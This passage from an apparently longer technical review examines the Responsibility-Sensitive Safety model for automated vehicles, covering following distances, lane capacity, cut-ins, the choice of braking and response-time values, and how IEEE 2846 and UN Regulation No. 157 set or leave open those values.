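In the study's basic scenario, the formula gives a lane a capacity of about 2,750 cars an hour on a wet road, compared with about 1,900 on a dry one. The front car can brake at only 6.5 m/s² in the wet, while the rear car still brakes at 5 m/s², so their stopping distances are closer together and the gap shrinks. Much of the capacity lost to RSS distances comes from the difference between the two braking rates, which a wet road can narrow.

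Le Vine and colleagues doubt that manufacturers will copy the gaps human drivers leave. A driver who follows too closely can blame human error after a crash, but an automated car's software records the decision, and its stored sensor data show what happened. A shorter gap also saves passengers almost no time; it benefits traffic as a whole, while the manufacturer may have to pay for any crash.

### Simulations of RSS traffic

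The capacity formula assumes that all cars travel at the same speed and never change lanes. Traffic simulations drop both assumptions. Mattas, Makridis, Alonso Raposo and Ciuffo (2019) simulated RSS on a motorway in *How the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Framework Affects Traffic Flows on a Freeway Microsimulation Scenario*. Koopman and colleagues say the study compares RSS with human drivers under various parameter values. Ahn and Kim cite it among studies showing that RSS makes adaptive cruise control safer but can reduce traffic flow, because cars keep more distance than necessary.

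That agrees with the arithmetic for cautious values, but it can't be generalized to the whole formula, which gives between 955 and 2,950 cars an hour in the first table, depending on the values used.

*Simulating deployment of connectivity and automation on the Antwerp ring road* models a real road network without RSS, varying the mix of vehicles, the time gaps they aim for and the amount of traffic. Automated cars could make traffic worse, depending on demand, but those that also communicate with each other might improve it. Communication could help an RSS car mainly by shortening its response time. In the basic scenario of Le Vine and colleagues, cutting the response time from 0.4 seconds to zero raises capacity by 27 percent.

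Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested a modified formula. They replaced the maximum acceleration with the car's acceleration a moment earlier, counting braking as zero, and added a small gap for when the cars are stopped. They put the original and modified versions into two automatic controllers and ran them on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded in Shanghai, 223 of which were near-crashes.

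With the modified formula, the cars drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and left smaller gaps. They also did much better than the human drivers in the near-crashes. In most of these events, the average minimum time-to-collision rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other.

This is encouraging evidence about the assumed acceleration, which adds 25 m to Intel's gap at 90 km/h. But the modified formula no longer covers a car that starts to accelerate just as the car ahead brakes, so the original proof does not apply unless something else prevents this case. The change also caused some unstable acceleration, and Hassanin and colleagues had to adjust both controllers. The instability probably arose because the required gap now jumps whenever the car starts to accelerate. At 90 km/h, with Intel's other values, accelerating at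 just 1 m/s² raises the gap from 64 to 71 m, so a car at a safe distance may have to brake because it began to accelerate.

The study measured speeds and gaps in separate episodes of car-following. Smaller gaps should mean more cars per hour, but these episodes are not enough to predict how traffic on a whole motorway would behave.

### Does RSS ask for more space than safety needs?

Ahn and Kim argue that it does. They trained a neural network on the highD drone recordings of German motorways to predict each vehicle's speed from the vehicles around it. Inside the network, numerical weights express how strongly one vehicle is related to another. A second program then searched for a simple formula that reproduces these weights, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It found:

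d = (v_r² + v_f + a_r + v_r) / (2 v_f)

Here a_r is the rear car's current acceleration, and Ahn and Kim chose the 2 to fit the recorded distances. Their results use speeds in km/h. If both cars travel at the same steady speed v, the formula reduces to v/2 + 1, which is one metre more than the half-the-speedometer rule taught in German driving schools.

Ahn and Kim compare this with RSS using a response time of 1 second, a maximum acceleration of 4 m/s² and braking of 4.9 m/s² for both cars. They report that RSS requires about 9 m more when the speeds are equal. At 90 km/h, their table gives 46.0 m for their own formula and 55.7 m for RSS, but the RSS formula with the stated values gives 49.0 m. The other equal-speed RSS entries are too high by the same 6.7 m, so about two thirds of the difference appears to be an error or an unstated extra margin. Removing the remaining 3 m would raise capacity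 at 90 km/h from about 1,670 to 1,760 cars an hour.

The argument for safety is even weaker. Ahn and Kim checked both formulas against the recordings, which contain no accidents. RSS gave distances 10 to 30 m longer than the real ones, and their own formula gave distances up to 10 m longer, so they conclude that both prevent crashes. But any distance in the recordings would pass that test, even a tailgater's, because nobody crashed. The comparison doesn't show whether either formula leaves enough room for an emergency stop, because it doesn't consider one.

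Ahn and Kim's formula also contains no braking rate or response time, so an engineer cannot adapt it to better brakes or a wet road. They count the smaller number of inputs as an advantage, since unnecessary parameters could make a model too conservative. But the formula still depends on the recorded drivers' assumptions about brakes and reactions, which are now hidden. Ahn and Kim did not simulate or measure traffic flow, so they base their conclusion about flow entirely on the difference in distance.

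### Braking that builds up gradually

In Mobileye's paper *Vision Zero: Can Roadway Accidents be Eliminated without Compromising Traffic Throughput?*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a driver-assistance system that brakes gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. Existing emergency systems wait until a crash is close and then brake very hard, at up to 1.5 g in some cars, which can cause a collision from behind.

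In the gentler profile, braking increases at a steady rate j, called jerk, until it reaches a_min,brake. It then stays constant until the car stops. For a rear car that starts with no acceleration and is fast enough to reach full braking, the build-up takes T = a_min,brake / j seconds, and the safe distance is:

d = v_r T − j T³/6 + (v_r − j T²/2)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

The paper recommends no values. With both cars at 25 m/s, a jerk of 4 m/s³ and Intel's braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the rear car's braking takes 1 second to build up. During that second the rear car covers 24.3 m and slows to 23 m/s, and it then needs another 66.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 m, so the safe gap is about 51 m. A lane of such cars would carry about 1,600 cars an hour, compared with 955 for Intel's starting values.

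However, this formula has no separate response time and assumes that the car releases the throttle and begins to brake the instant the gap becomes unsafe. Adding half a second at constant speed for sensing and computing raises the gap to 64 m and lowers capacity to about 1,300, the same as Intel's values without acceleration. Building up the braking gradually makes the ride smoother but adds about 12 m to the gap compared with braking at the full 4 m/s² from the start. The apparent saving in road space comes from leaving out the delay and the assumed acceleration.

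Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for their claim about throughput without measuring throughput. Their main comparison is with lower speed limits, since reducing a limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes a journey take 66 percent longer. But the same reduction hardly changes throughput with Intel's values, under which a lane can carry about 1,080 cars an hour at 50 km/h and 1,060 at 30 km/h.

They also say that the system would intervene only when a driver is not careful, and that most drivers would have no problem with it. Whether that is true depends on the values used in the formula. At 105 km/h, the values above require a gap of 68 m, or 2.3 seconds. Nearly half of the gaps that UDV measured around that speed were under 2 seconds, so the system would be braking for at least half of those drivers. They could then keep longer gaps, which takes up more road, or use the off switch described in the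 paper and lose the protection.

The paper argues more convincingly that gentle braking for an obstacle that isn't there does little harm, because it doesn't jolt the driver and gives the car behind time to react. Engineers can therefore make the system more sensitive and let it work at high speeds. The paper's estimate that the system would prevent roughly 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes is much less certain, because it follows from the assumption that the system fails in fewer than 1 percent of dangerous situations.

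### Cut-ins

A long gap also invites cut-ins, which the single-lane proof does not cover.

An automated car follows another at 90 km/h with Intel's gap of 89 m. A third car, 5 m long, moves into the middle of the gap at the same speed. The automated car now has 42 m in front of it and needs 89 m, so it must make the proper response. If it holds its speed for the 1-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it has a safe distance again after about 1.4 seconds of braking. By then it has slowed to 69 km/h and the gap has grown by only 4 m, so the distance is safe mainly because the car is now slower than the one ahead.

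To return to 90 km/h, the car has to fall back another 43 m, and the next driver may fill that space too. Yet falling back 47 m in total delays the passengers by only 1.9 seconds at 90 km/h. If somebody cuts in once every kilometre for 20 km, the journey takes 38 seconds longer than its usual 13 minutes. The common complaint that a cautious car would be pushed backwards for ever is therefore exaggerated, at least for its passengers. The repeated braking is a bigger problem for the drivers behind.

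Le Vine and colleagues checked whether drivers would have room to cut in. On a busy Los Angeles motorway, at average speeds of 29 to 42 km/h, drivers who changed lanes moved into gaps that averaged 33 to 46 m. In all but the high-speed-train scenario, the automated cars in the study left less than 15 m at those speeds, too little for the average cut-in. Intel's values require 22 to 34 m over the same range, which is closer to the gaps drivers accepted. The averages also include drivers who squeezed into much shorter gaps. At motorway speeds, where Intel's gap approaches 90 m, drivers have plenty of room to cut in.

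How hard an automated car should brake after a cut-in is a choice. In *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020) simulated an RSS car that holds its speed for 1 second, then quickly increases its braking to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) until it is safe again. This suited their aim of finding out in which cut-ins a car can avoid a collision. On a crowded motorway, braking that hard would be harsh when another car has only taken up some of the gap.

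Widening the gap slowly, as Althoff and Lösch suggest, would be much gentler. In the example, driving 1 m/s slower than the car ahead restores the 89 m gap in about 47 seconds. Until then, the car is in a dangerous situation by the RSS definition, and the theorem does not guarantee its safety. The real danger is fairly small on a dry road. Even with a 42 m gap, if the car ahead brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², a car that holds its speed for a second can avoid a collision by then braking at 5.6 m/s².

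### How braking spreads backwards

The cut-in also affects the cars further back. If the next automated car was also following at exactly 89 m, its gap becomes unsafe as soon as the first one slows down, and it brakes after its own response time. If the first car stays at 69 km/h, the second is briefly safe again at about 80 km/h, but it is still closing in and has to slow further. A third car then has the same problem, although no one has cut in front of it.

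If each car kept 20 m more than its safe distance, the second car would not be too close until the first had almost finished braking, so it could ease off early instead of braking at 4 m/s². But the extra 20 m would lower the lane's capacity from 955 to about 790 cars an hour. The capacities in the first table are upper limits because they assume cars keep no extra distance to absorb a disturbance.

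Simulations of other traffic models show how such disturbances reduce flow. In *Communication and Computing Resource Optimization for Connected Autonomous Driving* (2020), the average spacing between cars fluctuated strongly when it was far from the safety distance and settled as it got closer. A cut-in pushes the spacing away from that distance again. *Fast Low Fidelity Microsimulation of Vehicle Traffic on Supercomputers* found that a road can briefly carry more than its long-run capacity, but later periods of lower flow cancel the gain. It attributes a drop in capacity to a stop-and-start wave.

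Slip roads cause the same difficulty at a fixed place. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022) simulated a motorway where signals control when cars may join. The 60 cars already on it started at free-flow speed, spaced at exactly their safe distance of 26.5 m, which gives the greatest possible flow. Flow past the second slip road fell below that maximum under both control methods tested. The fall was on average 15 percent larger with the method that used less accurate traffic measurements.

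## Values in IEEE standards and in UN Regulation No. 157

The values one manufacturer chooses affect everyone who shares the road, which is a reason to choose them collectively, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues urged in 2017. The engineering body IEEE and the United Nations have each done part of this work. IEEE lists the assumptions that a safety model must consider, and a UN regulation sets following distances in metres.

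### Assumptions without numbers

IEEE (2022) published its standard 2846-2022 in April of that year. It concerns what automated vehicles assume about the people around them, and it applies to RSS and to other safety models. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) goes through common driving situations and lists the limits that a model must assume for other road users in each. Several of these limits correspond directly to RSS numbers:

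| Situation of the ego vehicle | Limits to assume for the other vehicle | Matching RSS numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | Hardest braking | Maximum braking |
| Driving beside a vehicle | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time | Lateral acceleration, response time |
| Driving with a vehicle behind as well as ahead | For the vehicle behind: hardest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time | Maximum acceleration, minimum braking, response time |
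| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | Hardest acceleration, weakest braking | Maximum acceleration, minimum braking |

Other situations include junctions, crossing pedestrians and road users hidden from view.

The slides give all these limits as symbols rather than numbers. A developer must assume some upper limit on the front car's braking, but either 8 m/s² or 12 m/s² would count as considering the assumption. With both cars at 60 km/h and Intel's other values, the safe gap is 52 m for a limit of 8 m/s² and 58 m for a limit of 12 m/s².

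The standard restricts the choice a little, because the limits must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the slides define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A developer could hardly claim that nobody brakes at 5 m/s². But the definition sets no rate below which a movement may be left out of a model, and with enough recordings, even very rare braking has a measurable rate.

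The standard also omits most of the values that determine a following distance, because three of the four RSS numbers describe the ego vehicle rather than other road users. Suppose two manufacturers both assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². One uses Intel's values for its own car and needs a following distance of 52 m at 60 km/h. The other claims a response time of 0.75 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and a minimum braking of 6 m/s², and needs only 26 m.

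IEEE (2023) later published a white paper on how several formal safety models use these assumptions. In it, IEEE favours formal models because engineers can verify them, which makes the vehicle's decisions more transparent. RSS suits this purpose well because its numbers closely match the standard's limits.

### Advice on finding the values

IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) is meant to help developers choose values by collecting research on how people and vehicles move. It covers 30 documents and records details such as country, weather and sample size.

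In the slides, pedestrians at a crossing without signals averaged 1.5 m/s. For people crossing a junction illegally, one source gives an average of 1.8 m/s and a maximum of 4.6 m/s, while another entry gives a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s. That is about 45 km/h, the speed of a world-class sprinter. The measurements show that such a speed is possible, but someone still has to decide whether a driver should expect it from any pedestrian.

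IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice for applying the standard, addresses the choice of values more directly (IEEE, 2025). It offers ways to identify values for a particular situation, update them as the situation develops, and validate them by analysing how the safety model behaves with them. For example, a developer might try a maximum braking value of 8 m/s² on recorded traffic and check how often the car brakes and how many collisions it avoids.

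Such a test shows the consequences of a value before anyone relies on it. But the result depends on the performance objective, and the guidance allows different kinds of objective.

An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, does not appear to change this division of labour. IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote these documents, describes the amendment's scope as a minimum set of assumptions and does not mention prescribed values. The 2022 scope puts a list of model attributes and verification methods in an "informative" part, meaning guidance, but the amendment's scope drops that label. The standard still does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that following it does not guarantee a safe system.

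### Following distances in law

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without constant supervision but need a driver who can take over. According to the UN treaty record, it came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

For speeds up to 60 km/h, the text published by UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets a minimum time gap that grows with speed. The last column below adds the safe gap from Intel's RSS values, with both cars at the same speed:

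| Speed | Time gap, cars and vans | Distance, cars and vans | Distance, buses and lorries | RSS with Intel's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 8.9 m | 16 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 22.2 m | 32 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 30.6 m | 41 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 40.0 m | 52 m |

At 60 km/h, the legal minimum for a car is about half of Intel's distance and a little shorter than the 30 m given by the German half-the-speedometer rule. At that speed, a lane of 5 m cars that all kept the legal minimum would carry about 1,900 cars an hour, compared with 1,055 at Intel's distance.

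The regulation's distances follow a simple pattern that allows a closer comparison. From 10 to 60 km/h, the time gap for cars is 1 second plus a hundredth of a second for each km/h. With speed v in m/s, the distance is therefore:

d = v + 0.036 v²

Without the assumed acceleration, the RSS formula for two cars at the same speed has the same form:

d = ρ v + ½ (1/a_min,brake − 1/a_max,brake) v²

The two agree if the response time is 1 second and the braking rates are, for example, 5.1 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. In effect, the regulation uses Intel's response time, somewhat stronger braking by the rear car than Intel uses, and no acceleration. Other pairs of braking rates fit equally well, and the match does not show that the drafters reasoned this way.

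Besides keeping to the table, the system must avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes "up to its full braking performance". This requirement gives no figure for maximum braking, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a collision because the car ahead braked harder than 8 m/s².

The slowest response time in the Autoware measurements described earlier was 1.42 seconds. A system that takes that long to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 35 m if the car ahead brakes from 60 km/h at 12 m/s². A gap of 26.7 m would comply with the table but would not prevent a crash. The manufacturer would have to leave more room or shorten the system's response time. The table therefore gives only a minimum, and the distance a manufacturer needs depends on its own values for response time and braking.

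Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers to the minimum following distances of the country where the car is driving. Under the German half-the-speedometer rule, the minimum at 130 km/h would be 65 m, compared with 152 m using Intel's values.

When another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore the gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. The drafters wanted to avoid disturbances that grow as they pass from car to car. This rule is close to the gradual recovery that Althoff and Lösch recommended, and gentler than the RSS proper response.

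### Which cut-ins a system must survive

The system has no duty to avoid every cut-in collision. UNECE requires it to avoid a slower car that cuts in and keeps its speed if the time-to-collision satisfies:

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the difference between the two speeds. The time counts from when the intruding car's front wheel reaches 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

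The criterion comes from a stopping calculation like the one in RSS. The automated car holds its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the speed of the car in front. The gap shrinks by 0.35 v_rel in the first stage and v_rel²/12 in the second. Dividing the total by v_rel gives the time in the criterion.

If a car travelling at 10 km/h cuts in front of an automated car travelling at 60 km/h, the limit is a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 21 m. If the other car is travelling at 50 km/h, the limit is about 0.6 seconds, so the automated car must handle a gap as small as 1.6 m.

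That tiny gap is enough only under the criterion's assumption that the other car does not brake. The requirement about a braking car ahead does not cover braking after such a cut-in, because it excludes cases where a cut-in has reduced the gap below the minimum following distance. RSS with Intel's values would classify the same situation as dangerous and require the car to brake, whether or not the other car had slowed.

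The regulation also describes a "competent and careful" human driver, whom manufacturers can simulate to find out which collisions are preventable. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, set out how this imaginary driver behaves:

- The driver allows the neighbouring car to wander 0.375 m within its lane, then needs a further 0.72 m of sideways movement to recognise the risk.
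- For the next 0.75 seconds, the driver lifts off the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s².
- Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².
- The driver makes this emergency stop only if the time-to-collision is 2 seconds or less.

At speeds of 60 and 10 km/h, this driver needs about 26 m after recognising the risk, compared with the 21 m in the cut-in criterion. But the driver may recognise the risk earlier, because the criterion applies only once a wheel is well inside the lane.

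### Testing RSS against the regulation

Mattas and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the cut-in criterion and the model driver with RSS and with a model of their own, the Fuzzy Safety Model. They used quite different RSS values from Intel's:

| Number | Mattas and colleagues | Intel's starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, ego vehicle | 0.75 s | 1 s |
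| Maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Minimum braking | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 1 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
| Lateral braking | 1 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| Lateral margin | 30 cm | 10 cm |
| Safe gap at 60 km/h | 20 m | 52 m |

They chose values to match the model driver where they could, and said that the values were open to discussion.

A simulated car that followed at exactly 20 m would enter a dangerous situation whenever the car ahead slowed slightly. The researchers therefore started the RSS car farther back, so that the gap would still be safe if the front car braked at 6 m/s² during the 0.75-second response time. At 60 km/h this gives 32.5 m, almost the same as the model driver's 2-second gap. A car at this speed may therefore need 12.5 m beyond the 20 m RSS distance to follow smoothly.

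The Fuzzy Safety Model takes its name from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. RSS treats a gap as either safe or dangerous, while the fuzzy model gives it a degree of danger from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion. One of its two danger measures resembles the RSS distance without its acceleration term. It uses a safe distance based on comfortable braking of 3 m/s² and an unsafe distance based on hard braking of 6 m/s². Both distances use 7 m/s² as the other car's maximum braking. The second measure applies when the ego vehicle is closing in on the other car, and it can lead to harder braking.

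With the paper's values, the fuzzy driver model starts braking gently when the gap between two cars at 60 km/h falls below 43 m, and brakes at 3 m/s² when the gap reaches 18 m. At the regulation's minimum distance of 26.7 m, the model would already brake at about 1.9 m/s². A car can therefore legally keep a gap at which the model would brake. The two are legally compatible because the model serves to identify preventable collisions, and manufacturers may control their cars in any way that is at least as safe.

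The researchers tested all four models on the highD recordings of German motorways and found 99 severe cut-ins. The human drivers had avoided every collision, so a good benchmark should classify all 99 as preventable, as RSS and the fuzzy model did. The model driver crashed in 9 cases, and the model based on the regulation's cut-in criterion crashed in 14. In those cases, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s² because they saw the other car coming and slowed early.

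This is a serious problem for a legal benchmark because the regulation treats a collision as unpreventable if the model driver crashes. An automated car could therefore be approved even if it crashes in situations where ordinary drivers do not.

The researchers also checked for unnecessary braking, using 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes:

| Model | Pairs in which it braked | Share |
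|---|---|---|
| Regulation's cut-in criterion | 0 | 0% |
| Competent and careful driver | 3 | 0.001% |
| RSS | 786 | 0.3% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 15,782 | 6.5% |

RSS braked far less often than the fuzzy model but much harder, in one case slowing the car by 25 m/s. Mattas and colleagues argue that other values would change how hard RSS brakes but not its all-or-nothing character. That is reasonable, but the lateral values they chose probably also affect how often it brakes. These values require a lateral gap of 1.4 m between two cars driving straight. Two cars that are 2 m wide and centred in adjacent 3 m lanes are only 1 m apart, so they would always be too close.

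In some simulated cut-ins, RSS caused a collision by making the ego vehicle brake as a precaution. The ego vehicle was much faster than the other car and would have passed in front of it if it had kept its speed. The fuzzy model checks for this situation.

RSS also failed a few times at very high speeds when the car ahead braked much harder than 6 m/s². The researchers acknowledge that these collisions resulted from the chosen value, and a more cautious one would have prevented them.

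### A second comparison of the four models

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, ran the same four models on a larger set of situations. They work at the Dutch research organisation TNO. From the highD recordings they took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, and 482 cases of a car ahead braking at more than 2 m/s². Because the recordings contain no collisions, they made the situations harder by running each one with ten starting time gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. The table shows the number of runs that ended in a collision:

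| Model | Cut-ins (3,620 runs) | Cut-outs (8,190 runs) | Braking car ahead (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's cut-in criterion | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Competent and careful driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

RSS had the fewest collisions in every column. For the details of the models, the study refers to Mattas and colleagues, whose RSS car could brake at up to 7.6 m/s², while their fuzzy model was limited to 6 m/s². RSS may therefore have had fewer collisions than the fuzzy model partly because it could brake harder.

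The difference is greatest when the car ahead brakes. RSS and the fuzzy model account for both cars' stopping distances, while the other two models respond only when the time-to-collision is short.

The 2,202 collisions in the top row are not necessarily acceptable under the regulation. The study applied the cut-in criterion to a situation covered by a separate requirement to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes fully. Many runs also began with gaps far shorter than the smallest gap the regulation allows at any speed.

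The model driver's result deserves similar caution. In the simulations by Mattas and colleagues, this driver avoided every collision with a braking car ahead, but it started 2 seconds behind and began to react as soon as the front car braked. In the TNO study, the driver often started much closer and reacted only when the time-to-collision was short. Because the driver's results range from no collisions to 1,303, using it as a benchmark requires specifying precisely when the reaction starts as well as how long it takes.

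de Gelder and Op den Camp were mainly interested in how testers simplify real traffic. The regulation's cut-in tests, for example, assume that the other car keeps a constant speed. When the researchers replaced real situations with simplified versions, the results often changed. For a braking car ahead, versions like the regulation's missed many failures that occurred with the recorded movements. They recommend that the regulation should require manufacturers to justify their simplifications. Even a good value for response time or braking can pass a test that leaves out the difficult part of the situation.

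### Who chose the numbers, and why

IEEE's working group includes vehicle manufacturers, suppliers, mobility companies, universities and governments. Its members could agree on which quantities matter without agreeing on their values. Setting the values would have affected how each company's cars drive.

Governments and industry both helped set the numbers in the UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an online archive of the drafting papers, lists a 2019 submission on minimum following distance from KATRI, a Korean vehicle-testing institute. It also records that in January 2020 Japan proposed performance thresholds for the cut-in tests, the trade bodies for car makers and suppliers commented on the deceleration thresholds, and the Joint Research Centre commented on the test procedures.

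The published reasons for these values are brief. In a meeting report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, Korea's expert said that the time gaps came from traffic rules and the reference deceleration values from UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers the brakes of passenger cars. He suggested using the equivalent regulation for heavy vehicles. A braking regulation is a sensible source for minimum braking because it sets a level that approved cars must reach, but it does not show how hard the car ahead might brake.

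Traffic rules are a less independent source of values. Using them makes an automated car behave as human drivers are legally expected to, but it also carries over the original lawmakers' judgment about following distance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when a UN group prepared the extension of Regulation No. 157 to higher speeds in 2021, it again wanted distances in line with traffic rules.

Mattas and colleagues defend the other requirements more fully. They say the drafters tried to avoid arbitrary values by using physical considerations such as braking distance and sensor reaction time, and that the developers of the model driver drew on extensive observations. The cut-in criterion allows 0.35 seconds in total for perception and for the brakes to reach 6 m/s². That is demanding, since the Autoware vehicle described earlier averaged 0.52 seconds before its brakes began to act.

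The same paper distinguishes between requirements on results, such as avoiding a certain cut-in, and requirements on operation, such as keeping a certain time gap. It warns that an arbitrary operating rule can force manufacturers into worse designs and harm traffic flow. On this view, writing Intel's 52 m into law would be riskier than using RSS to decide which collisions a car should be able to avoid. With the second approach, a car with fast sensors and good brakes could follow more closely, as long as it still avoided those collisions.

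### What regulators have adopted

Mattas and colleagues report that RSS and their own Fuzzy Safety Model were both proposed for that second role in the amendment, and that their model was accepted. They compared RSS with their own model using RSS values they had selected, and they acknowledge that 99 cut-ins is a small sample. But they published the values and made their simulation framework openly available, so others can repeat the comparison with different values.

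*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) examines how competent and careful the regulation's two current driver models are, including the fuzzy model. Comparisons with real drivers in critical situations suggest that the models do not behave like the drivers they are supposed to represent.

Some regulators have set individual values that an RSS user could adopt. In slides from January 2022, IEEE identified only two such values in existing regulations. UN Regulation No. 157 treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German provision lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

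The German figure is effectively a legal value for maximum braking. Combined with Intel's values for the other three parameters, it would increase the safe distance from 52 to 55 m at 60 km/h and from 89 to 97 m at 90 km/h. The manufacturer still chooses the response time, maximum acceleration and minimum braking.

The newest UN rules rely less on fixed numbers. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes a draft global regulation for automated driving systems, which a UN working party adopted in January 2026 and passed on for formal adoption later that year. The draft requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver and to be free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must show this with a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitor their vehicles on the road.

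GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a plan to exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they already have approval under the new UN regulation on automated driving. Cars with those systems would then no longer have to keep the following distances in Regulation No. 157's table, such as 26.7 m at 60 km/h. Their manufacturers could use RSS to justify a following distance, but the approval authority would still have to judge whether a competent and careful driver would accept the values used to calculate it.
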